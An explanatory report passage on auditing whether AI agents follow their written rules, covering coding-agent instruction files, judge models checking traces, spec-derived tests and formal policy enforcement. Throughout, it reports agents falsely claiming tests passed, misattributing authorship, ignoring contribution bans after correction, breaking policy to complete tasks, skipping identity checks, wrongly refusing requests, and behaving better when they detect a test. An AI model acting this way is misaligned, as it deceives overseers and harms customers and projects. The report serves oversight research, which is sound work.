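Copilot's average was 66.0%, Claude Code's 52.2% and Codex's 51.2%. Voria and colleagues repeated these comparisons using only instructions with at least three applicable commits, then only those with at least five. Copilot's lead over Claude Code remained statistically significant both times, but its lead over Codex did not. Codex had only 117 tested instructions before this filtering.

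Copilot's remaining lead over Claude Code is small. Voria and colleagues measure it with Cliff's delta, which is the probability that a randomly chosen Copilot instruction has a higher compliance rate than a randomly chosen Claude Code instruction, minus the probability that it has a lower one. Delta would be 1 if the Copilot instruction always had the higher rate, and 0 if higher and lower were equally likely. Here it was between 0.12 and 0.15.

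It is also unclear whether Copilot's higher score is due to the agent itself. The three agents worked in different projects with different instruction files, and an agent with easier instructions will score higher. Voria and colleagues didn't adjust for these differences and present the gap only as an association.

Agents followed instructions on implementation details, such as naming and code style, 63.6% of the time on average, and instructions on testing 49.2% of the time. This was the only difference between categories that remained significant in both checks. Excluding the smallest categories, agents were least likely to follow instructions on the development process, which include commit formats and branch names, at 34.0%. But only 50 of these instructions were tested and only seven had five or more applicable commits, so their differences from other categories were no longer significant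 in the stricter checks.

Few security instructions could be tested. The model found 99 that were explicit, actionable and observable, but only 48 of them (48.5%) got an accepted script, compared with 62.9% of all instructions. Only 18 of those 48 had a suitable commit to check. Average compliance for these was 58.6%, but 18 instructions from 268 repositories are too few to support any general statement about security, especially if some of their scripts are unfaithful to the instructions.

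Voria and colleagues found that instructions on architecture (72.5%) and testing (67.5%) got scripts more often than average, so their worry that serious rules would be harder to script than trivial ones was mostly unfounded. Security was an exception. One possible reason is that a rule such as "never expose customer data" covers many different mistakes, whereas a rule on where to put test files covers one.

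### How far the average could be off

Some errors overstate the agents' compliance. Of the 4,123 accepted scripts, 62.3% report compliance when a commit contains nothing relevant to the instruction, because they search for violations and find none. Voria and colleagues anticipated this and ran each script only on commits that touched the right type of file. But the filter checks only file type. A rule about database queries in Python code would count as applicable to a commit that changes only a Python script for resizing images, and the agent would be recorded as following the rule even though the commit involved no database queries.

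Scripts that mistake an example for the rule inflate the reported non-compliance, as do old violations in files that the agent touched. The reported figure is therefore not necessarily a minimum, although Voria and colleagues call it one because of the permissive scripts. Elsewhere in the paper, they acknowledge the over-strict scripts and concede that they can't quantify the net effect.

As a rough calculation, suppose that 71.3% of the tested scripts are faithful, as in the sample, and that the other 28.7% give meaningless verdicts. If all the meaningless verdicts were passes, the faithful scripts' average pass rate would be (59.8 − 28.7) / 71.3 = 44%. If they were all failures, it would be 59.8 / 71.3 = 84%. Neither extreme is likely, but the range is wide even before allowing for irrelevant commits and old violations. The 59.8% figure is therefore not a precise estimate of how often agents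 obey their files, though it does make it very unlikely that they follow nearly everything in them.

### What the agents would have done without the file

An agent can comply with an instruction by coincidence. CamelCase is the usual style for method names in Java and JavaScript, so most models would use it unasked. An agent may also copy the style of the surrounding code and ignore the instruction file. Voria and colleagues observed no commits from the same agents without the instruction, so they can't distinguish these cases from ones where the instruction influenced the agent. They argue that their criteria favour project-specific rules, which an agent is less likely to follow by accident, but their own camelCase example is a common convention, which suggests that the criteria only partly solve the problem.

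An auditor who only checks whether the code meets the rule doesn't need to know why it does. The reason matters to a programmer deciding whether a sentence in the file has any effect, and to anyone who expects the same file to control a model with different default behavior. McMillan's marker separates the file's effect from the model's defaults, because no agent used it in sessions without an instruction file.

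Huang, Que and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-IF*, estimated how much compliance scores are inflated by rules that agents would follow anyway. They ran coding tasks with a rule left out to see what agents did by default, and labelled the rules that went against this behaviour. Where they lacked such evidence, they assigned the labels by judgement. All 12 models scored 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points lower on the rules that opposed their defaults than they did overall. Because these rules supplied about half of the verdicts, the average gap between them and all other rules was about twice the average gap from the overall score, or about 12 points. A judge model helped decide most of the verdicts, so these figures also contain some error.

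Yang, He and Zhou (2026) make a more direct comparison in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*. They gave four agents tasks from open-source projects that have rules on AI-written code. In some runs, the rule was only where the project had put it, often in a document the agent would have had to open. In others, the researchers also copied it into `AGENTS.md` and made sure the agent would load that file.

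Adding a rule to the instruction file made a large difference to compliance with some rules and none with others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 truthfully disclosed the use of AI in 11 of 30 runs without the rule in the file and 23 of 30 with it. GPT-5.5 ran the checks required before submission in 23 of 25 runs (92%) whether or not the file included the rule. An auditor who saw only the finished work might have wrongly credited the file for GPT-5.5's compliance.

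Some of the projects ban AI contributions. When the ban wasn't copied into `AGENTS.md`, none of the agents declined to contribute. When it was, three of them still never declined, and GPT-5.5 declined in 3 of 30 runs. A study of commits can't measure compliance with such a ban, because an agent that obeys it submits no commits.

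## Checking agents' runs against rules taken from their prompts

A commit records what a coding agent delivered but not the steps it took. To find out whether the refund agent asked for approval before or after it paid, an auditor needs the trace, and somebody has to check it against each rule. A shop with thousands of conversations a day won't pay people to do that, so researchers have tried using language models to extract the rules from an agent's prompt and check its traces against them.

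### From prompt to verdict

Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, describe AgentPex, a tool of this kind from Microsoft Research. It works in three steps:

1. *Normalise the trace.* Different products record their runs in different formats. AgentPex converts each recording into the same parts: the system prompt, the tool descriptions, and all messages and tool calls in order.
2. *Extract the rules.* A model reads the prompt and the tool descriptions and writes out single, checkable rules. Its instructions are to include only rules that the text states outright, and to return an empty list if there are none. Separate lists cover what the agent writes, the order of its steps, forbidden sequences of tool calls, and the inputs each tool accepts. The model also predicts, from the customer's request, which tool calls the agent should make and how the database should look at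 the end.
3. *Score the trace.* For each list, a judge model looks for evidence in the trace and gives a score from 0 to 100, depending on how many violations it finds and how serious they are. The total is a weighted average, but it can't be higher than the lowest score on any list marked as critical.

In one example, Sophia, an airline customer, had seven reservations and suspected she had booked some by mistake. AgentPex extracted 68 rules about the agent's messages and 36 about the order of its steps. The agent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, looked up the reservations, pointed out the clashing dates and cancelled the two bookings Sophia chose. It got full marks on the benchmark because the database ended in the right state and the agent had given her the right information.

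AgentPex gave the same conversation 85 out of 100. It found four minor style faults, including a remark that Sophia's itinerary "now makes more sense", although the prompt bans subjective comments. In four messages the agent had also written to her and called a tool at the same time, which the prompt forbids. The agent also hadn't looked up the reservations again to confirm that the cancellations had worked.

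That last finding differs from the others because it comes from the predicted plan. Checking again is sensible, since a tool can fail without reporting an error, but Sharma and colleagues don't trace the requirement to any sentence in the prompt. An auditor measuring compliance should report such findings separately, so that the agent doesn't fail an audit over a rule that came only from the checking model.

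### Full marks and broken rules

Sharma and colleagues ran AgentPex on 424 traces from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench that simulates customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024), GPT-4.1 (2025) and o4-mini (2025), so the figures don't describe current models.

Claude completed 58 of its tasks with full marks, and in 48 of those (83%) AgentPex found at least one procedural violation. Of the 723 violations Sharma and colleagues counted, 449 were messages in which Claude combined text with a tool call, which a customer would hardly notice. In 11 cases Claude did a sum without using the required calculator tool. The sum they quote, $248 + $259 = $507, was correct. They ask whether skipping the calculator is a fault or a sensible shortcut, and suggest that prompts should distinguish binding rules from advice.

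The comparison between models is more useful to a buyer.

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces with full marks for the outcome | 41.4% | 37.5% | 38.6% |
| Average score for the order of steps | 59.2 | 63.7 | 80.6 |
| Messages combining text and a tool call | 449 | 29 | 0 |
| Required identity checks skipped | 0 | 0 | 7 |

The three models achieve about equally good outcomes. But in seven cases, o4-mini changed a customer's account without first checking who the customer was, which the other two never did. These are errors in the order of steps, yet o4-mini has by far the best average score for step order, so a company that looked only at that average would have picked the model with the most dangerous fault.

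Newer models also complete tasks by breaking rules, which *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls "corrupt success". In the 131 cases from τ-bench that it analysed manually, GPT-5 made many kinds of errors, while 78% of Kimi's errors consisted of misstating or breaking the policy.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a low score for the agent's messages predicts a failed task. Failed traces scored 56.9 on average and successful ones 70.2. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen failed trace scores lower than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AgentPex reached 0.680, so it would put about one pair in three in the wrong order. With a cut-off at 65 points, it flagged 48% of the failed traces.

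This moderate result doesn't settle whether the judge applies the rules correctly, because an agent can break a rule and still succeed, or follow every rule and fail. Only a comparison with human readers can settle that, and the one in the paper is small. It covers only the telephone company:

- People reviewed 15 of the judge's verdicts, 13 violations and 2 passes, and found no false alarms among the 13.
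- They looked up 10 extracted rules in the prompt. Nine were faithful, and one had lost a condition.
- They looked for 10 passages of the prompt in the extracted rules and found 9.

Even though all 13 flags were correct, the true share of false alarms could still be about 21%, and two passes are too few to estimate how many violations the judge misses. An error like the lost condition could also cause many false alarms in practice. If the shop's approval rule lost the words "above €200", AgentPex would report a violation for every small refund.

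The method is attractive because it is cheap. Checking one trace took about nine calls to GPT-5 mini and 139 seconds, and cost $0.019, so checking ten thousand traces would cost about $190.

### Rules that the agent never opened

Traces can also show whether the agent ever saw the rule. Yang and colleagues, whose experiment with copying rules into `AGENTS.md` was discussed earlier in connection with commits, built the benchmark RepoComplianceBench for this purpose. It has 106 reported bugs from 49 open-source projects with rules on AI contributions. A rule may ban such contributions, require contributors to disclose the use of AI, require certain checks before submission, or reserve a step for a human. They tested four agents on it: Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, and Codex with GPT-5.5.

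When the researchers left the projects' files as they were, the agents opened the relevant policy file in only 12 of 347 runs (3.5%), not counting runs in which the software had already loaded the rule. In 242 of the 248 violations, the agent never opened the policy. Like the refund of the clearance lamp by an agent that hadn't opened `refund-policy.md`, these violations don't show how an agent treats a rule it has read. Even when Dang and colleagues told agents where the documents were and instructed them to look, the agents searched for the policies in only 28.9% of runs.

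To see what agents do once they know the rule, Yang and colleagues sent each agent that had broken one a single message naming the clause and asking for a correction. GPT-5.3-Codex, which had run the required checks in 1 of 25 runs, ran them in all 27 runs where it received the message. But agents usually did not withdraw a banned contribution after the message. Sonnet withdrew it in 7 of 30 runs, DeepSeek in 4 of 27, GPT-5.3-Codex in 2 of 30 and GPT-5.5 in none of 30.

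Yang and colleagues conclude that agents will add a step to finished work but seldom undo the work, and they advise projects that are serious about their bans to enforce them outside the agent. Their test of the bans is strict because it counts commits and a draft description in a closed test environment in place of a real submission. An agent that prepares a patch for its user has arguably not yet contributed to the project, though this defense is weaker once a message has quoted the ban and asked the agent to withdraw.

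The checking method is more cautious than AgentPex's. A program first settles what the records show directly. The judge model then answers a short list of fixed questions with yes, no or uncertain, and must cite evidence from the trace for every answer. An "uncertain" answer counts against the agent, as does a citation to evidence that isn't in the trace. The judge is also given the identity of the model that was actually running. This exposed runs in which GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek disclosed the use of AI but signed the work as Claude. In other runs, an agent claimed that all tests had passed, although the command log contained no matching test. A judge that read only the agent's closing message could have passed both kinds of run.

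### Tests written from a specification

An auditor who waits for real conversations can check only the situations that customers happen to bring up. Auditors can instead generate test cases from the written rules before the agent goes into use.

Rehan (2026), in *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)*, tests agents against written specifications using several separate instances of Claude Sonnet 4.5. A person writes a specification containing the agent's tools, its policies in order of priority and a decision tree. One instance turns this into tests, and another edits the agent's prompt until the agent passes them. Ordinary code, rather than a judge model, compares the agent's tool calls and structured answers with the expected ones.

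The instance that edits the prompt could tailor it to the tests, so between 30% and 60% of the tests are hidden from that instance. The hidden tests may reword a customer's request or use a borderline case, such as an order worth exactly the refund limit.

Rehan also checks whether the tests catch faults in the prompt. Once the prompt is finished, a third instance deliberately damages it, for example so that the agent skips the identity check. If the agent with the damaged prompt still passes all the visible tests, the tests have a gap. The *mutation score* is the share of damaged prompts that fail at least one test. It excludes the 13% of planned changes that had no effect on the agent's behaviour.

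The experiment covered four agents, for customer support, data analysis, technical emergencies and expense claims. Each had a first specification and a revised one with new requirements, and Rehan ran every version three times.

| | First specification | Revised specification |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in which the agent passed all visible tests | 11 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Hidden tests passed | 97.3% | 77.7% |
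| Mutation score | 95.9% | 100% |

The last two rows include only the trials that succeeded in the first row. With the revised specifications, an agent that had passed every visible test still failed more than a fifth of the hidden ones. A vendor that tuned its prompt on the visible tests and reported only those results would have claimed a 100% pass rate.

In some of the failed trials, the editing instance fixed one test but broke another because the two tests relied on different readings of an ambiguous sentence. If "top customers" is undefined, for instance, one test may require the agent to ask what the user means, and another may require an answer. Rehan's remedy is to add examples for unclear terms to the specification. This added detail makes behaviour easier to check because every test can then require the same thing.

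Microsoft's *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT* describes a similar tool, which is open source. A model turns a plain-language description into a list of permitted and forbidden behaviours, which a policy expert can correct. The software generates test conversations from the list, runs the agent on them and records the traces. A judge model then scores each trace, citing the behaviour at issue and the action that decided the verdict.

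In Microsoft's example, a travel-planning agent refuses something it should have done in two of five scenarios and breaks a policy in three. A single combined score would hide that the agent is both too strict and too lax. A stricter prompt might well reduce the policy violations but increase the wrongful refusals.

In Microsoft's experience, fuller descriptions of tools, policies and limits in a specification usually lead to more precise tests. Microsoft warns against treating the test results as a compliance certification or a substitute for human review.

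### Two model specifications, tenet by tenet

The same approach can be applied to a developer's rules for all its models. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?*, an audit presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, split Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable tenets and OpenAI's Model Spec into 197. An auditing agent called Petri pressured models in multi-turn conversations, and the researchers searched separately for simpler failures that Petri had missed. They compared suspicious transcripts with the specification before counting a violation. They tested seven models on each document.

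| Specification | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution | Claude Sonnet 4: 15.0% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 2.0% |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | GPT-4o: 11.7% | GPT-5.2, medium reasoning: 3.6% |

The table gives violation rates in conversations designed to provoke violations, so everyday rates are probably lower. The two companies' figures aren't comparable, because each row measures different rules. The improvement within each row is large. The severity of the worst violation by an OpenAI model also fell from 10 to 7 on a ten-point scale.

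The audit can't show how much of the improvement came from training on the specification, from better training in general, or from models recognising that they are in a test. Anthropic regards this last possibility as a growing problem because many capable models can tell when they are being tested, and may then act more cautiously than they would in real use. It revised Petri partly to make the scenarios harder to recognise as tests.

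One group of remaining failures arose when a business had given the model a persona and a user asked whether it was an AI. A shop might, for example, call its agent Marta and say she has twenty years' experience. The persona may make the model less likely to follow an honesty rule that its developer wrote for every product.

### How often judges are wrong

Most of these methods depend on a judge model at some point, and judges can both miss violations and flag ones that didn't happen. *PROBE* (2026) compared a judge with two human annotators on 207 decisions about four policies. The annotators, who were among the paper's authors, agreed almost perfectly. They found violations in 20% of the cases, while the judge found them in 77%. The judge missed four violations, and 121 of its flags, about three quarters, were false alarms. For one policy in the critical category, all of its flags were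 wrong.

In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), a committee of three recent models (Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3) made the opposite mistake. People had marked five of 30 runs from the ClawsBench benchmark as violations, and the committee found one of them. It still agreed with the people on 24 of the 30 runs, or 80%, but a judge that passed every run would have agreed on 25.

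An agreement rate alone is almost useless when violations are rare. Microsoft's internal studies found that its judges typically agreed with people 80% to 90% of the time, while two people agreed with each other about 90% of the time. Those figures are encouraging if violations were common in the sample. But if only one case in ten was a violation, a judge could agree with people 90% of the time without finding any.

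In *AgentLTL* (2026), a judge and a formal check each decided whether the facts in an agent's answer were supported by its trace. They agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 traces. But the judge accepted only 6.4% of the answers and the formal check 20.9%, and two raters accepting answers independently at those rates would agree 75.4% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement like the Fleiss' kappa used for the Model Spec judges, was 0.09, barely above the 0 expected by chance.

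Running a judge several times doesn't help much if it repeats its mistakes. The judge in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) agreed with itself 98.2% of the time but with τ²-bench's own scoring only 56.2% of the time. Part of that gap may be legitimate, since the benchmark scores outcomes and a judge may mark down an agent's procedure. But we can't tell from the judge's high self-agreement whether it or the benchmark is right.

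Judges do better on narrow questions. On 200 labelled cases in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), they agreed well with people on whether a coding agent had read certain files or damaged its working environment. They struggled to tell whether it had followed its instructions overall, because that requires keeping track of every action in a long log. A judge checking the €200 rule faces the same difficulty when a customer receives one refund at the start of a conversation and another at the end.

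If a shop knows how often its judge errs, it can correct the overall violation rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026), on judges that miss defects in live transaction agents, recommends a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose the judge flags 3% of the shop's conversations, wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones and detects 60% of the real violations. The true violation rate is then (0.03 − 0.01) / (0.60 − 0.01), or 3.4%. If the judge detects only 20% of the real violations and the other figures stay the same, the true rate is 10.5%. The shop can learn these error rates only by having people label a sample of conversations with enough real violations to measure what share the judge misses.

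### One model in several roles

Errors are harder to notice when the same model, or a closely related one, does several of the jobs. In the AgentPex study, GPT-5 mini both extracted the rules and judged the traces. Suppose it extracted the shop's limit as "any single refund above €200", although the policy's limit applies to the total refunded on an order. An agent that refunded €150 twice on the same order without approval would then pass, even if the judge checked the trace several times, because the judge applies the extracted rules.

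Rehan's pipeline goes further, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the tests, edited the prompt, damaged it and played the agent. Separate instances with restricted access prevented the prompt editor from copying the hidden tests, but they couldn't remove blind spots that all the instances share. For example, Rehan reports that safety training led the instance writing the tests to avoid truly hostile or obscene messages, so the tests of how agents handle abuse were too mild. Rehan recommends that people write those tests.

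AgentLTL deliberately uses a judge that is not one of the models under test. This removes one possible source of bias, but the verdict may still depend on which model the auditor picks as judge, as with the Model Spec judges.

Two other safeguards seem more dependable. One is to have a person approve the extracted rules. There were 104 rules for the airline's messages and order of steps, which whoever wrote the policy could read in an afternoon, and the corrected list would then serve for every conversation. The other, used by Dang and colleagues, is to have a model write each check as ordinary code. One of their projects, SymPy, limits the first line of a commit message to 71 characters, so the checker finds each commit the agent made and measures that line. The model can still get the rule wrong, but only once, in a short program that people can inspect.

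Code can't replace the judge for every rule. Dang and colleagues began with 1,759 rules from the projects' documentation, but only 823 became checkers. Of the others, 770 concerned things that wouldn't appear in the records, and the rest failed the filters for quality and scope.

### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose the shop tests the €200 rule in 300 conversations and finds no violations. The true violation rate, *p*, could still be above zero, as with McMillan's 524 functions without a marker. If the runs are independent, the chance that all 300 are clean is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. At a rate of 1%, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, and at higher rates it is even lower. The shop can therefore state with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%.

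Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate. To get that limit below 0.1%, the shop would need about 3,000 clean runs. Yang and colleagues use a more cautious, two-sided interval, which excludes only failure rates above 1.2% after 300 clean runs. For high-risk rules, such as those on identity checks, Rehan recommends repeating each test 50 times with no failures allowed, though these repetitions weren't run in the study. Even after 50 clean repetitions, the failure rate could still be as high as 5.8%.

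The 1% figure also depends on what the shop counts as a run. If only one conversation in twenty involves a refund above €200, then 300 ordinary conversations contain about 15 that test the rule. Even if the agent follows the rule in all 15, its violation rate could still be as high as 18%. This can easily happen when the list of rules is long. In Dang and colleagues' tests, only about a quarter of the rules applied.

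Repetition can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose the 300 runs come from 30 invented customers with ten conversations each. If the agent's behaviour depends almost entirely on the customer's story, the shop has learned about as much as it would from 30 runs, which is still consistent with a rate of 9.5%.

A weak judge has a similar effect. If it detects only one violation in five, 300 runs without a flag put the rate of *detected* violations below 1%, but the real rate could be close to 5%.

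Finally, the calculation covers only conditions like those in the test, and more runs don't help if the model behaves better when it detects a test. Traces of real conversations largely avoid that problem, but a shop can collect them only after letting the agent pay out real money.

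## Translating written rules into formal and enforced ones

Checking traces finds a wrong refund only after the money has been sent. To prevent one, software outside the model has to test each refund request against the rule, so someone first has to translate the rule from English into a condition that a program can evaluate.

### One rule in temporal logic

Suppose the shop adds a rule to the refund agent's prompt: "No refund without the customer's earlier confirmation." The rule concerns the order of events, and the usual notation for such rules is *linear temporal logic* (LTL), which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The version used here applies to finite runs, because every conversation ends.

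Treat the trace as a row of steps with one event each. Two statements are true or false at every step:

- `c`: the customer confirms a refund at this step.
- `r`: the agent issues a refund at this step.

The shortest translation of the rule is `¬r W c`. `¬` means "not", so `¬r` is true at any step where the agent issues no refund. `W` means "weak until" and requires `¬r` to be true at every step before the first `c`, or throughout the run if `c` never comes. The agent therefore must not issue a refund until the customer has confirmed.

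Now suppose a customer confirms a refund for a kettle. The agent refunds the kettle and then, without asking, a toaster from the same order, which she had wanted the shop to replace. This run satisfies the formula, because a confirmation came before both refunds. A shop that wants a new confirmation for every refund needs a longer formula:

`(¬r W c) ∧ G(r → N(¬r W c))`

Here `∧` means "and", `→` means "if … then", `G` means "at every step", and `N` means "at the next step, if there is one". The first half is the old formula. The second half applies it again after each refund, so the agent may not issue another until the customer confirms again.

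| Run | One confirmation is enough: `¬r W c` | New confirmation for every refund |
|---|---|---|
| refund | Violated | Violated |
| confirmation, refund | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| confirmation, refund, confirmation, refund | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| confirmation, refund, refund | Satisfied | Violated |

Both formulas are reasonable translations of the English sentence, and they disagree only on the last run. Neither checks that the confirmation and the refund are for the same item. If the customer confirms the kettle and the agent refunds only the toaster, the run is "confirmation, refund", and both formulas accept it. Basic LTL works with statements that are either true or false, so it would need a separate `c` and `r` for every item in the shop to catch this. Practical policy languages instead compare the item number in the confirmation with the one in the refund.

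### From the formula to a check

To enforce `¬r W c`, software has to remember one fact about the conversation:

```
confirmed = no

when the customer confirms:
    confirmed = yes

when the agent requests a refund:
    if confirmed = yes, run the refund tool
    otherwise, block the request
```

For the stricter formula, the program also sets `confirmed` back to `no` whenever it runs the refund tool.

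This works because the rule is broken at a definite moment, when an unconfirmed refund request goes out, and the software can block that request. The promise "Every confirmed refund will be paid" is written in LTL as `G(c → F r)`, where `F` means "at this step or a later one". No single request breaks this promise, because the agent can still pay later until the conversation ends, and by then there is no request to block.

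The program also needs a reliable way to detect `c`. If the customer types "I suppose so", a model has to decide whether that is a confirmation. The shop could instead send her a button and record the click. It shouldn't let the agent record the confirmation, because the agent could record one that never happened.

With such a button, the shop can prove that its software enforces the formula. The software runs the refund tool only if `confirmed` is `yes`, and only the customer's click can set it to `yes`. So if the agent has no other way to issue refunds, no conversation can contain a refund before a confirmation, whatever the model writes. This proof covers every future conversation, which 300 clean test runs cannot do.

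Proving something about the agent's own choices is harder. AgentProof, a tool in the survey by Dantas and colleagues, checks agents whose possible steps a developer has laid out in advance as a graph. It takes less than a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes, and 55% of the 18 workflows it examined failed a rule requiring a human to approve a step. Most agents in use choose their steps as they go, so they have no complete graph to check.

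### How well models translate

Anyone with hundreds of rules will want a model to write the formulas. Dantas and colleagues describe several methods for this, which differ mainly in how they handle complicated or ambiguous sentences. NL2LTL matches an instruction to a ready-made pattern. NL2Spec has the user clarify ambiguous requirements. Hierarchical semantic decomposition splits a complex requirement into simpler parts.

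The survey separates formulas that are merely well formed from those with the right meaning:

| Target language | Well formed | Right meaning |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | Above 90% for leading models | 44.4% to 86.11%, depending on how the method resolves ambiguity |
| PDDL, a language for planning problems | 96.1% (GPT-4o) | 24.8% (GPT-4o), 34.2% (best fine-tuned model) |

These numbers are weak evidence of how a current model would translate a refund rule. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the LTL range comes from a 2023 paper. PDDL describes a planning task, with its starting situation and goal, rather than a prohibition. The LTL studies didn't involve agents, and the three survey authors who later rescreened them each judged them to be outside the survey's scope. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the PDDL figures as very low. The gap between the two columns matters more than the exact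 values because it means a grammar check will pass most of the wrong translations.

Dantas and colleagues conclude that no current system can turn ambiguous prose into verified specifications in open-ended domains. No study they reviewed got the rate of wrong meanings below 10% in those domains. Their main search ended in May 2026, and a repeat in September found ten relevant papers that the first had missed, so they may have overlooked a better system. A better system would also be hard to test, because the tester needs an independent account of what the rule means. In a new domain there may be nothing but the ambiguous sentence, and more computing can't establish whether the shop wanted one confirmation or several.

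### Proofs about the wrong rule

Suppose the shop wanted a confirmation for every refund, but the model produced `¬r W c` and nobody noticed. The proof about the `confirmed` program would still be valid and the audit report would show no violations, but the customer who wanted a new toaster would get a refund anyway. Dantas and colleagues call this false assurance. Tests written from the same formula would miss the mistake too.

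A wrong name in a formula can do more damage than a wrong operator. If the formula defines `r` as a call to `refund_issued` but the tool is called `issue_refund`, then `r` is never true and every run satisfies the formula, so a verifier would approve even an agent that refunds everyone without asking.

One way to find such errors is to write two translations and look for a run on which they disagree. The shop's manager can then judge that run without reading LTL, by answering a question such as "She confirmed the kettle. May the agent refund the toaster too?" Dantas and colleagues list automated comparison of candidate translations as a direction for further research.

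### Amazon's policy languages

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells a product that both translates written rules and enforces them. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced its release in March. A gateway between the agent and its tools checks every request against the policy. The original policy language, Cedar, evaluates each request without regard to what happened before it, as InfoQ (2026) explains. Cedar can limit the size of a refund, but it can't require an earlier confirmation. In August AWS added Dogwood, which extends Cedar with conditions on earlier events in the same session.

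AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* demonstrates the translation on the written rules of an invented bank:

1. The software splits the document into single rules.
2. It sets aside those that Dogwood can't express.
3. It translates the rest, using a list of the agent's tools with their inputs and outputs.
4. A compiler checks that each policy is well formed and refers only to names that exist. If a policy fails, the software translates the rule again with the error messages in view, for a limited number of rounds.

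The last step would catch the mix-up between `refund_issued` and `issue_refund`, but not a missing second confirmation. AWS returns every policy next to its English sentence for a person to compare, because validation "doesn't confirm that the policy says what its author meant".

The bank's rules show why someone has to make that comparison. One rule requires a supervisor's approval for refunds of more than $500. The resulting policy compares the charge number in the approval with the one in the refund, so approval for one charge can't be used for another. But it checks only the amount of the current refund, so an agent could refund $300 twice on one charge without approval.

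Another rule blocks a transfer if the total over the past 12 hours would exceed $50,000. Whether failed attempts count is unclear from the English, but the policy counts them. If the agent requests a transfer of $60,000, the gateway blocks it but keeps the $60,000 in the total, so even a $100 transfer in the same session will be blocked for the next 12 hours. AWS calls counting attempts the safer reading for a cap and advises authors to specify whether they mean the attempt or the outcome.

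According to AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*, the gateway makes deterministic decisions, denies requests by default, and logs each decision with its context. These guarantees cover only requests that pass through the gateway, and only the policy as translated. They are the vendor's claims about its own product, though outsiders can inspect Dogwood's open-source specification and reference implementation. AWS doesn't report how often the translations are correct. An organization can reduce the risk of a wrong translation by first running the policy in a mode that, according to AWS, records what it would have decided without blocking anything.

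AWS does advertise an accuracy figure for a different product, Automated Reasoning checks, which compares a model's answers with a written policy and could flag a message in which the refund agent wrongly promises a refund for clearance goods. The figure comes from the title of AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025). AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* says the figure applies to "unambiguous translations from natural language to formal logic". The 99% is therefore a maximum for unambiguous translations, and it doesn't show how well the product handles a sentence like the shop's confirmation rule. Since June 2026 the product has had separate procedures for repairing faulty rules and clarifying ambiguous terms.

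### Microsoft's Agent Control Specification

Microsoft published the Agent Control Specification (ACS) in June 2026. It is an open standard for where and how software should check an agent, and it works with existing policy languages, such as Rego. It doesn't translate prose into policies, so a person or another tool has to write them.

ACS defines eight points at which a check can run: when the agent starts and shuts down, when the user's message arrives, before and after each call to the model, before and after each tool call, and before the final answer goes out. Where a check runs determines what it can prevent. A check after the tool call can still keep a customer's file from reaching the model, but it is too late to stop a refund. At each point, the policy can allow the action, warn, deny it or refer it to somebody else. If the check itself breaks down, ACS is designed to block the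 action.

Unlike Amazon's gateway, ACS keeps no history of its own. The program that runs the agent has to pass in a snapshot with everything the policy needs, including earlier tool calls and approvals. For the confirmation rule, the shop's program would have to add each confirmation to the snapshot. If it didn't, the policy would block every refund. If it left in an old confirmation from another order, the policy would allow refunds it should block. ACS aims to guarantee that the same policy and snapshot produce the same verdict in any programming language, and Microsoft tests this by comparing its versions, but the guarantee doesn't cover whether the snapshot is correct.

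Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* reports results from a demonstration agent for a bank. The bank required verified authorisation before the agent read or changed the data of certain sensitive customers. An existing check worked for deposit accounts, but the services for loans, brokerage and client records were added later and never called it. In 72 test prompts, the agent broke the requirement 8% of the time. A stricter system prompt reduced this to 6%, and a single Rego rule for all services reduced it to 0%. None of the three versions refused a legitimate request.

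The fall from 8% to 6% is a difference of at most two prompts, so it is weak evidence that the stricter prompt had any effect. The zero is more convincing because a mechanism explains it. Microsoft produced all the figures itself, using synthetic cases generated by its own testing tool, ASSERT. It warns that the figures illustrate the method and don't measure how common such failures are in real use.

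### Rules that software can and cannot enforce

In the bank's case a field in the customer's record settled the question. Many rules have no such field.

| Rule for the refund agent | What the software would check | Can it be enforced? |
|---|---|---|
| Get approval before refunding more than €200 | The amount, and an earlier approval | Yes |
| Open `refund-policy.md` before any refund | The file path, and the order of the calls | Yes |
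| Refund only within 30 days of delivery | The delivery date | Yes, if the software receives the date |
| Never write card numbers in the order notes | A classifier's confidence that the text contains one | Partly |
| Be warm towards upset customers | Nothing definite | No |
| Keep goodwill payments proportionate to the trouble caused | Nothing definite, though a cap can limit the loss | No |
| Act in the customer's interest | Nothing definite | No |

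Dogwood also can't enforce some exact rules, for technical reasons. It has no calendar, so it can't enforce a ban on transfers at weekends and on bank holidays. It also can't add up transfers across a customer's sessions, so a customer could get past the shop's €200 limit with €150 today and another €150 on the same order tomorrow, in a new session. The shop's payment system would have to keep the total.

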